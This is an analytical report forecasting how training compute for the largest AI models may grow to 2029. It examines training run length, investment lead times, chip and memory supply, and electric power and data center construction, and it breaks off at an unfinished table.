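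The May 2027 date is when growing run length reaches an economic optimum of 8.6 months, while the March 2029 date is when two compute trends meet at an assumed cap of 12 months. The higher cap explains about a year of the gap, because run length takes about that long to grow from 8.6 to 12 months at 1.4x a year. The rest comes from the two analyses using different samples and fits.

This difference matters less for a projection to 2029 than it might seem. Each year without longer runs lowers the largest run's compute by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 relative to the unbroken trend. If run length stopped growing in May 2027, the largest run at the end of 2029 would be 2.4 to 2.9 times smaller than on that trend. If it stopped growing in March 2029, the largest run would be only about 1.3 to 1.4 times smaller. Both analyses assume an abrupt stop, but companies will probably reach their limits at different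 times, which would spread the slowdown over several years.

The rate after the stop is also uncertain. Multiplying the growth in chip numbers by the growth in chip speed since 2018 gives 2.4x a year. Epoch's data on 500 AI supercomputers, as described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, show the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6x a year, or about 2.6x together. The 3.2x figure is based on few models and has a looser fit (an R² of 0.63, against 0.91 for actual compute), but it measures the hardware that frontier runs used. About 3x seems a fair central value.

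### Longer lead times

Lead times are another reason, besides run length, to expect growth to slow. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A company that rents a few hundred chips can start within days, but one that needs a new chip factory has to commit years ahead.

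| What the company needs | Its investment in computing | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

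Long lead times slow growth because investors limit their risk by scaling up in steps. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, so investors pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. The longer each step takes, the later they can make that decision.

In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing, growing about 2.2x a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would delay the cluster by only about two years. The five-year delay apparently depends on the waits accumulating from one round of investment to the next, which is the more speculative part of the argument.

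The argument also concerns a company's whole stock of computing rather than its largest training run. Epoch thought developers could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. That period ends in 2026 or 2027, close to when training runs may stop getting longer. If both happened together, developers would lose two of the ways to increase training compute faster than their total stock of chips.

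Epoch raised several objections to its own forecast of a slowdown. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if benchmarks better predicted a model's revenue. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, although projects of that size typically took one to two years. Epoch still expected a slowdown, but said the added lead time could be as little as four months per tenfold increase.

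The evidence since then is mostly against the stronger version. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, companies can build a gigawatt data center in about 2.1 years, roughly what the table above assumes. In 2025 Epoch AI didn't expect Meta's Hyperion site until late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of the project. OpenAI's spending on computing is also growing about 3x a year, faster than the 2.2x used in the original forecast.

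These building times cover only part of the lead time. Epoch AI measures from when satellite images or permits show that land clearing or construction has begun to when the site first reaches one gigawatt. Choosing the site, arranging power and raising money come earlier, and installing the chips and training a model can come later. The time from construction to operation also ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years across projects, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). A construction time of two years is therefore compatible with a total lead time of three or four years.

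OpenAI's own spending forecasts implied a later slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts them into FLOP, assuming that the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing at the historical rate. The projected compute follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. It includes all computing for research and development, including experiments, so it doesn't directly show how much the largest training run will use.

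### Adding chips or sites

If run length is limited, developers can use more hardware at once by building larger clusters, connecting several sites or adding chips partway through a run. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across more than one cluster, and OpenAI has done the same with GPT-4.5.

If run length stays fixed, the computing power behind the largest run would have to grow 4x a year to sustain 4x growth in training compute. It has been growing about 3.2x a year, so the yearly growth factor would have to rise by a quarter, or by more than half to sustain 5x growth. The capacity of the largest single site has grown at roughly the same pace, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Using two or three sites together could supply the missing growth for a year or two, but a developer would have to keep adding sites to repeat the gain.

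Total chip supply sets a harder limit. New AI computing capacity grows only about 2.5x a year, so a training run that grows 4x a year needs a share of that capacity that rises 1.6x a year and quadruples in three years. That share has room to rise because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025. But once the leading companies hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on total production, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out.

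Developers can probably make up for fixed run lengths at first by concentrating more hardware on one run, but they can't do so indefinitely without faster chip production. This argument is therefore stronger for 2027 than for 2029.

### How a slowdown would show up

The two causes would show up differently in the data. If runs reached their maximum length, durations would level off while the computing power used for each run kept growing at its old rate. If lead times were the cause, companies' total computing power would slow first, and the largest runs would follow a year or two later. Monitoring construction sites would therefore reveal this kind of slowdown earlier than training figures could. A limit on run length would be harder to detect, because only 19 of the 42 models in Epoch's sample had a usable estimate of duration.

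If growth fell from 5x to 3x a year, the largest training run would be a factor of 1.7 below the old trend after one year and 2.8 below after two. Epoch's "Confident" estimates can be off by more than a factor of 2.8, so the error in a single model's estimate could hide the slowdown for more than two years.

More models help average out such errors. Assuming release dates are spread evenly, the published fit implies that frontier models scatter around the line by a factor of about 2.2. This scatter can be used to estimate how long a new trend would have to run before its own 90 percent interval would typically exclude 5x.

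| Growth falls from 5x to | With eight usable estimates a year | With three a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 3x | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 2.5x | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |

Epoch's sample has about eight models a year, and three is a guess at how many might remain with greater secrecy. The calculation is rough and assumes that errors are independent, but Epoch's results show the same problem. Its fit to 27 months of notable models, from February 2022 to May 2024, was consistent with growth anywhere from 1.5x to 11.8x a year.

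Errors shared by many estimates could hide a slowdown for longer. The one-off doubling from a move to FP8, spread over two years, looks like an extra 1.4x a year. Longer training runs have been contributing the same amount, so if runs stopped getting longer, the move to FP8 could hide the change for two years. Overestimating the compute of recent models has a similar effect. If every estimate from the last year of a six-year sample were double the true value, true growth of about 4.5x a year would appear as 5x.

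Model performance alone cannot show how fast training compute is growing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) dates the acceleration at OpenAI to about February 2026, but it could come from better algorithms as well as from larger runs. Companies could resolve this uncertainty by publishing their compute totals, though Anthropic's McCandlish acknowledged, according to IT之家, that even Anthropic's limited disclosure hurts it competitively.

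Grok 4's record has stood for a long time, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown for the same reasons. Gemini Ultra's estimated record also stood for 14 months, from December 2023 to February 2025, until Grok 3 used nine times as much compute. If growth did fall to 3x a year in mid-2025, this might not be clear from public data until late 2027 or 2028. So in a projection made now, we can't assume that the 5x trend is intact just because no regression has detected a break.

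## Chip supply to 2029

Sales of AI computing capacity grow about 2.5x a year, so training runs that grow 4x a year have to take a larger share of the world's chips each year. How long this can continue depends on how fast manufacturers expand and how many chips the leading developers can win from other buyers.

### From silicon wafer to working cluster

An AI chip does its arithmetic on logic dies, small rectangles cut from a silicon wafer. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own dies, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The most expensive part of the finished chip is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Three companies make most of it and ship it to TSMC for advanced packaging, mainly by a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).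 Server makers build the packages into racks, and data center operators install them.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. A wafer therefore takes roughly five to seven months to become working capacity, so a six-month training run ending in December 2029 would have to use dies made by about the start of that year.

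The share of output that the AI industry uses differs greatly among the three main inputs. The table shows how much of each input the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025.

| Input | Main producers | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% by value |
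| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nanometer processes) | TSMC, with about 90% of output | about 12% |

AI chips already used nearly all the packaging and HBM, so their production could grow only as fast as suppliers added capacity or designers got more out of each unit. Advanced logic factories were also busy, but they mostly made chips for phones, PCs and networks, and AI companies could outbid the other customers for that capacity. Epoch AI therefore calls logic a "softer constraint" for 2024 and 2025.

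### Which input is scarcest

Packaging was the best-known bottleneck in 2024 and 2025, and TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity quickly. The midpoints of Epoch's ranges put its CoWoS capacity at about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected 100,000 by the end of 2026. Capacity therefore grew about 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025, and the projection implies growth of 1.4x in 2026.

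The slowdown looks less severe once other packaging companies are included. Tom's Hardware's *Global semiconductor foundry market hit a record $320 billion in 2025* cites a later Counterpoint projection that industry-wide advanced packaging capacity could grow by about 80 percent in 2026. Supply also seems to be catching up with demand. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, which uses figures from the market researcher TrendForce, puts TSMC's CoWoS shortfall at about 20 percent early in 2026 and about 10 percent by the end of the year.

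High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has probably replaced packaging as the scarcest input. Epoch AI thinks it may have been the tightest constraint by late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent. Memory's share rose partly because designers put more memory on each chip, so the increase alone doesn't prove a shortage, but it means a memory shortage now affects most of the cost of a chip.

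Memory makers plan to keep expanding, though more slowly than in 2025, when the HBM market nearly doubled to $35 billion. In December 2025 Micron forecast a market of about $100 billion in 2028, or growth of 42 percent a year. If spending on HBM grew at that rate, computing capacity could grow 2.5x a year only if each dollar of HBM supported 1.76 times as much computing as the year before.

AI has more room to grow in logic chip production, but that room is shrinking. If sales of AI computing capacity keep growing 2.5x a year and price-performance improves 1.35x a year, spending on AI chips will grow about 1.85x a year. Logic dies have stayed at 13 to 14 percent of component spending, so AI's demand for wafers should grow at a similar rate unless wafer prices change a lot. Assuming the world's advanced logic output grows 20 percent a year, AI's share would rise from 12 percent in 2025 to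 29 percent in 2027, 44 percent in 2028 and 68 percent in 2029. If sales of computing capacity grew 4x a year instead, to keep up with training runs, AI would need 73 percent of output in 2027 and more than all of it in 2028.

Designers would face the shortage before those percentages reached 100, because phone makers also need chips and can pay well. The 12 percent figure also combines older and newer processes. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometer process, while Google's TPUv7 and Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a 3-nanometer process, so AI's share of the newest production lines is probably rising faster than its share of the total.

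Logic chips are also the slowest input to expand. A new factory takes four to five years to open, so one that TSMC starts now would be too late for 2029. The company is already building several in Arizona and others in Japan and Germany, but their output through 2029 is largely settled.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, likewise expect that memory and logic could become the main constraints on AI computing in 2027 and 2028. This is partly because they forecast that companies will add more than 50 GW of data centers in 2027, so that buildings and power no longer limit chip installation. If construction falls short, chips may not be the tightest limit.

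In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. If computing per dollar also improves 1.35x a year, total computing supply would grow about 2.1x a year, somewhat below the current 2.5x. The forecast may already be too low. TSMC put AI accelerators at a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, and *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) puts AI chips at about a third by July 2026, though the two may define AI chips differently.

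### New sales and the installed stock

The 2.5x rate applies to new sales and has held since 2024. Epoch AI found that sales grew roughly 6x in 2023, because ChatGPT's success had set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Hints of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull in sales before Rubin's release.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. The two results are compatible because the earlier analysis fitted a single line to quarterly sales from 2022 to late 2025, which averages the 2023 surge with the slower years after it. One year of 6x growth followed by two of 2.5x averages 3.3x a year. The underlying estimates show the same pattern. The table adds up Nvidia's and Google's third-quarter sales for each year.

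| Third quarter of | H100-equivalents sold | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (Nvidia only) | 74,000 | |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3x |
| 2024 | 1.0 million | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.1x |

For a projection to 2029, 2.5x a year is the better rate, because nothing suggests that another surge like the one in 2023 is coming. It is also close to the growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips since 2019, which Epoch AI puts at about 2.3x a year.

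A training run, however, can use any working chip, including those sold in earlier years. This installed stock equals past sales minus retired chips. If sales grow by a steady factor g each year and few chips retire, the stock eventually grows by the same factor, and the latest year's sales make up 1 − 1/g of it. At 2.5x growth, the latest year's sales make up 60 percent of the stock, and the latest two years' sales make up 84 percent.

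The stock of chips can temporarily grow faster or slower than sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, and that sales during 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024. This implies sales of about 13 million in 2025. If installation lags sales by one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of the year. Sales growth of 2.5x would bring 2026 sales to 33 million. The next table continues from there, ignoring retirements.

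| Total sold by the end of (millions of H100-equivalents) | Sales grow 2.5x a year | Sales grow 2.1x after 2026 | Sales stay at the 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 137 | 123 | 87 |
| 2028 | 345 | 270 | 120 |
| 2029 | 866 | 579 | 153 |

Even with no growth in sales, the stock would nearly triple in three years, so training runs would keep growing, though more slowly, if chip production stopped growing. But the first column requires yearly spending on AI chips in 2029 to be about 12 times its 2025 level, even if price-performance improves steadily.

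### Chip generations through 2029

New chip designs can increase the supply of computing power without more factories. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s. A year later it sold about a million chips from its H100, H200 and newer Blackwell lines. That was 28 percent more chips, with three times the combined computing power. Each Blackwell chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s.

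Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap scheduled Rubin for the second half of 2026, an enlarged version called Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, and the next generation, Feynman, for 2028. Rubin is roughly on schedule so far. Nvidia has started shipping it but had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

Rubin could keep supply growing for a while. Nvidia rates it at about 17.5×10^15 8-bit operations a second, equal to nearly nine H100s or 3.5 Blackwells. It has the same 288 gigabytes of HBM as the latest Blackwell version, so each gigabyte supports 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. Memory supply seems to require that ratio to improve 1.76x a year, so Rubin provides about two years' worth of improvement. The real gain is probably smaller because Rubin uses a newer and more expensive type of HBM. Still, Rubin is the best reason to think that 2.5x growth can last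 through 2027 and much of 2028, and that the recent hints of a slowdown will prove temporary.

Developers who train in BF16 would gain much less, because Rubin is about 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell in that format. Switching from BF16 to FP8 speeds up Rubin 2.2 times as much as it speeds up an H100. A million H100-equivalents of Rubin, measured by FP8 speed, can therefore do only 45 percent as much BF16 training as a million H100s. As Rubin replaces older chips, world capacity in H100-equivalents will grow faster than capacity for BF16 training. Nesov's revised estimates suggest that Anthropic may still train in BF16, so this could affect some of the largest runs.

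The later generations offer less help before 2030. Nvidia's 2025 plan for Rubin Ultra put four dies in each package instead of two, with about 3.5 times as much memory. That doubles both the speed of a package and the logic it needs, and it uses more HBM per unit of computing than Rubin. Feynman might relieve the shortages, but it comes late. Blackwell began shipping in volume in the last quarter of 2024 and made up most of Nvidia's sales by the third quarter of 2025. If Feynman launches in the second half of 2028 and follows the same pattern, it will make up most of Nvidia's sales only from about mid-2029, too late for most training runs that finish that year.

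Google's chips are the largest alternative to Nvidia's. Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's total but only around 2.5 times the 0.8 million or so that Epoch's figures show Google buying a year earlier. The industry grew at the same rate over that year.

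Amazon's Trainium2 is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, and Amazon deployed roughly 575,000 of them in the third quarter of 2025. Trainium3, launched in December 2025, is about twice as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of computing over multiple years, including 1 GW of Trainium chips due in 2026.

These programs give developers more choice of suppliers but add less to total supply than their announcements suggest, because Google and Amazon depend on the same TSMC factories and the same three memory makers as Nvidia. Huawei has a separate supply chain in China but accounted for only about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

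### How long the share can keep rising

To stay on a 4x trend, the largest run's share of world chip capacity has to rise 1.6x a year, or about fourfold by the end of 2029, but from a very low level. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the middle estimate for the largest run completed by the end of 2026, needs about 145,000 H100s for 100 days in BF16 at 40 percent utilization. That is 0.3 percent of the 53 million H100-equivalents sold by then. On a 4x trend, the largest run at the end of 2029 would need 9.3 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 percent of the stock if sales keep growing 2.5x a year and 1.6 percent if they slow to 2.1x. Rubin's weaker BF16 performance could roughly double these shares, but they would still be small enough that the world will have the chips for one such run.

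Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. If a company keeps giving the same fraction of its chips to its largest run, its total computing must also grow 4x a year. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together already had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. It expected each of them to grow about 4x in 2026, which would bring their combined share to around 28 percent by the end of the year if world supply grew 2.5x.

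Epoch AI illustrated the problem in May with two companies that start with 20 percent of the world's stock of compute and grow 4x a year while that stock grows 3x. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. If the stock grew 2.5x a year instead, their share would double in 18 months and reach 80 percent in three years. The next table shows what would happen to OpenAI and Anthropic's share, which starts at 28 percent at the end of 2026.

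| Growth of world supply | Their share, end of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 37% | 50% | 66% |
| 2.5x a year | 45% | 72% | more than the world total |
| 2.1x a year | 53% | more than the world total | |

In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic could obtain well under 100 percent of the world's AI computing. Google owns about a quarter of it and keeps roughly half of that out of its cloud business. Meta owns another 10 percent, and about 10 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China. This leaves about a third of the total largely out of reach. If two-thirds is the most the two companies could obtain, they would reach that share in spring 2028 with supply growing 2.1x a year, in late 2028 at 2.5x, and around the end of 2029 at 3x.

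Chip supply would run short sooner if more developers kept growing 4x a year. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab) together had a little under half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If all five grew 4x a year while supply grew 2.5x a year, they would need every working AI chip by about September 2027, so at least some of them will have to grow more slowly than 4x a year.

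The leading AI developers can take chips from weaker competitors, and they have already started to. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. But the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May, which suggests that other buyers aren't giving up their chips easily.

Serving users also competes with training for chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Newer chips reduce the pressure somewhat, because they have improved more at running models than at raw arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6x. If demand is growing even faster, moving chips from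 customers to training will be expensive for companies.

Chip supply can therefore probably support fourfold yearly growth in the largest run through 2027 and for most of 2028. After that, the largest run could keep growing 4x a year for some time only by using a larger share of its company's chips. Otherwise, world production would have to grow 4x a year. Epoch calculates that this would require investment in AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and thinks it would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

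## Electric power to 2029

A wafer becomes working computing capacity in five to seven months, but a company that orders a large gas turbine today may wait five years for it. Most of the power for AI training through 2029 must therefore come from sites that companies have already started, or for which they already hold equipment and grid connections.

### Power needed by one run

A training run needs more power if it uses more compute, and less if it lasts longer or its chips do more work per watt. In yearly growth factors:

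growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

In an example from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, training compute grows 4x a year, while runs get 26 percent longer and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year. Power then grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3x a year. Power for the largest runs has grown 2.2x a year since 2018. GPT-4's cluster drew about 22 MW, and the one xAI used for Grok 3 had a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

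To forecast power demand in 2030, EPRI gave each of the three inputs a range.

| Input | Past growth per year | Assumed growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Energy efficiency | 1.26x to 1.40x | 1.33x to 1.52x |
| Run length | 1.25x to 1.5x | 1.1x to 1.2x |

Efficiency improved 26 percent a year in a sample of 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023, and 40 percent a year in nine widely used AI chips. EPRI averaged these rates to get its low assumption of 33 percent. The high assumption adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, which would bring a one-time doubling of efficiency, spread over five years.

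EPRI then combined the three ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each. Power per run grows 2.6x a year in the central estimate, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 2.2x to 2.9x. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The central rate is higher than the historical one mainly because EPRI expects run lengths to grow more slowly, so developers would need more chips running at once.

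EPRI acknowledges that this last step is debatable. If runs stop getting longer, developers may accept slower growth in compute. The forecast also leaves out supply limits, and EPRI says it is unclear whether anyone could power a 10 GW run by 2030.

More recent evidence about the starting point suggests somewhat lower power demand. The middle estimate for the largest training run so far is 5×10^26 FLOP. Completing that run in 100 days at BF16 would take 145,000 H100s, and the whole site would draw about 250 MW. EPRI's central growth rate would have put the largest run at 500 to 600 MW by now. The next table starts from 250 MW and assumes that compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 1.33x a year.

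| Assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 100-day runs | 0.7 GW | 2.2 GW | 6.7 GW |
| BF16, runs 15% longer each year | 0.6 GW | 1.7 GW | 4.4 GW |
| FP8, 100-day runs | 0.4 GW | 1.1 GW | 3.4 GW |
| FP8, runs 15% longer each year | 0.3 GW | 0.8 GW | 2.2 GW |

The BF16 rows may be too low, because Nvidia's Rubin chips improve much more in FP8. The projection also depends on its starting point. Nesov's earlier estimate of 1.3×10^27 FLOP assumed a 300 MW run that already used FP8. Fourfold yearly growth from that run, with no further gain from changing the format, would require about 8 GW at the end of 2029. A reasonable range for the largest run at that date is therefore 2 to 8 GW, which overlaps the lower half of EPRI's range for 2030.

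### How a site gets its electricity

Most data centers buy power from the grid. A developer applies to the local utility or system operator, which studies whether its lines and power plants can serve the new load and what it must upgrade first. The site also needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage from the transmission lines to a level the buildings can use.

Grid operators are receiving requests to connect large loads faster than they can study them. In Texas, for example, the queue of such requests grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, with data centers making up about three-quarters of it, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The highest demand Texas has ever recorded is 85 GW, so developers will clearly never build much of what is in the queue, but serious projects still have to wait behind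 speculative ones.

Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power, nearly always from natural gas. xAI did this in Tennessee with more than 400 MW of turbines, then scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection arrived. Running permanently without the grid is harder because breakdowns and maintenance limit a gas turbine's availability to 85 to 95 percent of the time, while data centers aim for at least 99.999 percent. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to be reliable enough.

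The spare turbines make the electricity expensive. The IEA puts its cost at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available 85 percent of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. For a 1 GW site running at 70 percent of capacity, paying $140 more per megawatt-hour adds about $860 million a year. An advanced AI data center costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its computing equipment, so the extra electricity cost each year is about 2 percent of that amount. An AI company will usually pay it if the site opens sooner.

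Whether it does open sooner is less clear. Manufacturers can build 50 to 60 GW of gas turbines a year. American buyers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, and the IEA's regional shares imply that the world ordered roughly 130 GW, more than two years of production. About 10 percent of the American orders were directly for data centers, and the rest came largely from utilities that expect demand to rise for several reasons. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world demand will grow 3.6 percent this year and lists industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning among the causes. AI companies therefore compete for turbines and transformers with buyers who have little to do with AI.

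Batteries handle changes in power demand that are too fast for gas turbines. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop together, and in one documented case the power draw of a block of AI servers rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical aircraft-derived gas turbine needs about five minutes to reach full output from a cold start. Batteries supply power in the meantime and protect the grid from the same swings. The IEA expects long-duration storage at data centers to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to 20 to 25 GW in 2030.

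Batteries can also help a site connect earlier. Grids are sized for their busiest hours and have spare capacity in most others. Under a flexible (or "non-firm") connection, a data center agrees to draw less power when the grid is strained, by slowing its computing or switching to batteries and generators. The utility can then connect it before finishing every upgrade. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that more flexible connections and better use of existing lines could allow up to 1,600 GW of the 2,500 GW of projects waiting worldwide to connect. Those totals include wind, solar and storage projects as well as data centers, so they don't show how much new load could connect.

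Nuclear contracts will supply little power for training runs before 2030 unless the reactor already exists. Amazon has a contract for up to 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft is to buy about 835 MW from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart in 2027. Data center operators also have agreements with projects for small modular reactors, a new type that manufacturers hope to build in factories. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts these agreements at 45 GW, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but they are conditional, and the first reactors will probably start only around 2030.

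### Lead times

The IEA estimates that the average wait for a transformer is two to three years. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, puts the recent wait for high-voltage transformers at five years or more. Horton is describing the large, made-to-order units that a gigawatt site needs, which probably explains most of the difference.

| Equipment or step | Typical wait | Arrival if ordered in December 2026 |
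|---|---|---|
| Transformers, average | 2 to 3 years | End of 2028 to end of 2029 |
| High-voltage transformers | 5 years or more | End of 2031 or later |
| Large gas turbines | About 5 years | End of 2031 |
| Grid connection in congested areas | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| Small modular reactors | First units around 2030 | After 2029 |

A six-month run that ends in December 2029 needs a working site by about June of that year, two and a half years from now. By these figures, a company starting from nothing today would usually be too late. Companies that expect to train at this scale must either already hold places in the queues, buy places from someone else, or combine smaller units that arrive sooner.

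Horton doubts that off-grid power would let a company build gigawatt-scale sites quickly. A private network of that size still depends on high-voltage transformers, and a site can't open without them even if everything else arrives within months. Horton does accept advocates' argument that solar panels and batteries allow fast construction for sites of around 100 MW.

Manufacturers are expanding, but they have reason to be careful. American power companies added more than 200 GW of plants between 2000 and 2005, and then the expected demand failed to appear. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff. Horton thinks this experience still discourages companies from building factories for an AI boom that might not last. If so, an order placed in 2027 is unlikely to take much less time to arrive than one placed now.

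### The dispute over 2027

Forecasts of new data center capacity for 2027 already differ by a factor of two. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis count about 60 GW of data centers under construction worldwide and expect 50 GW to open in 2027, about as much as the world had built in total through 2024. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter called an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 GW too aggressive on the *All-In* podcast. He expects about 25 GW.

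The SemiAnalysis forecast is based on a count of individual buildings. The firm tracks when construction starts on each one and how far it has progressed, and it marks down schedules that look unrealistic. Just 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, are at an advanced stage and due in 2027. Most are more than half finished, with their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. Several hundred smaller sites are also well advanced. Companies have signed binding leases worth almost $1 trillion so far this year, which gives them a strong reason to finish.

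Gerstner called the lower number a "hunch", according to SemiAnalysis's account of the podcast. The hunch has some basis, since every part of the supply chain has shortages and large construction projects tend to run late. Horton cites a Bloomberg count from earlier in the year, when only a third of the 12 GW of American campuses planned for 2026 was under construction.

SemiAnalysis has the better case on buildings and power. For Gerstner to be right, either the 40 campuses would have to open on time while nearly everything else was delayed into 2028, or many of the 40 would have to be delayed too, even though they have their equipment. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, and outsiders can't check most of it. But a Bloomberg count of projects that never broke ground is poor evidence about half-built ones.

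The lower figure may still be close for working computers. According to the IEA, analysts think memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling and other overhead, those servers would fill roughly 30 GW of data centers. Some of the 50 GW will hold ordinary servers, and memory production may exceed that estimate, but a lot of powered space could stand empty for a while.

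In 2027, the dispute hardly matters for the largest training run. If compute grows fourfold a year, that run would need 0.3 to 0.7 GW at the end of 2027, less than 3 percent of even Gerstner's figure. The dispute matters more for 2028 and 2029, because a year of delays would leave companies with fewer finished sites just as the largest runs reach several gigawatts.

### How much to discount a plan

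Announced gigawatts predict future capacity poorly, so forecasters need to weight each project by how far it has progressed. The best public evidence on how quickly projects advance comes from the IEA, which used satellite images to track 50 GW of planned gas plants at data centers.

| Stage of the gas plants | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No construction yet | Nearly 90% | 75% |
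| Preparing the site | 1% | 10% |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

In a year, about one-sixth of the gas plant capacity that had not started construction did so, and the completed share did not grow. A gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so a project that has only been announced today would have to break ground by about mid-2027 to be ready for a training run in the second half of 2029. If data centers start construction at the same pace as the gas plants, a little under a tenth of announced capacity would break ground in time.

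The weights below use this evidence and the figures in the 2027 dispute. They are rough judgments for large projects as of December 2026.

| Stage | What to look for | Share to count by end of 2027 | Share to count by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
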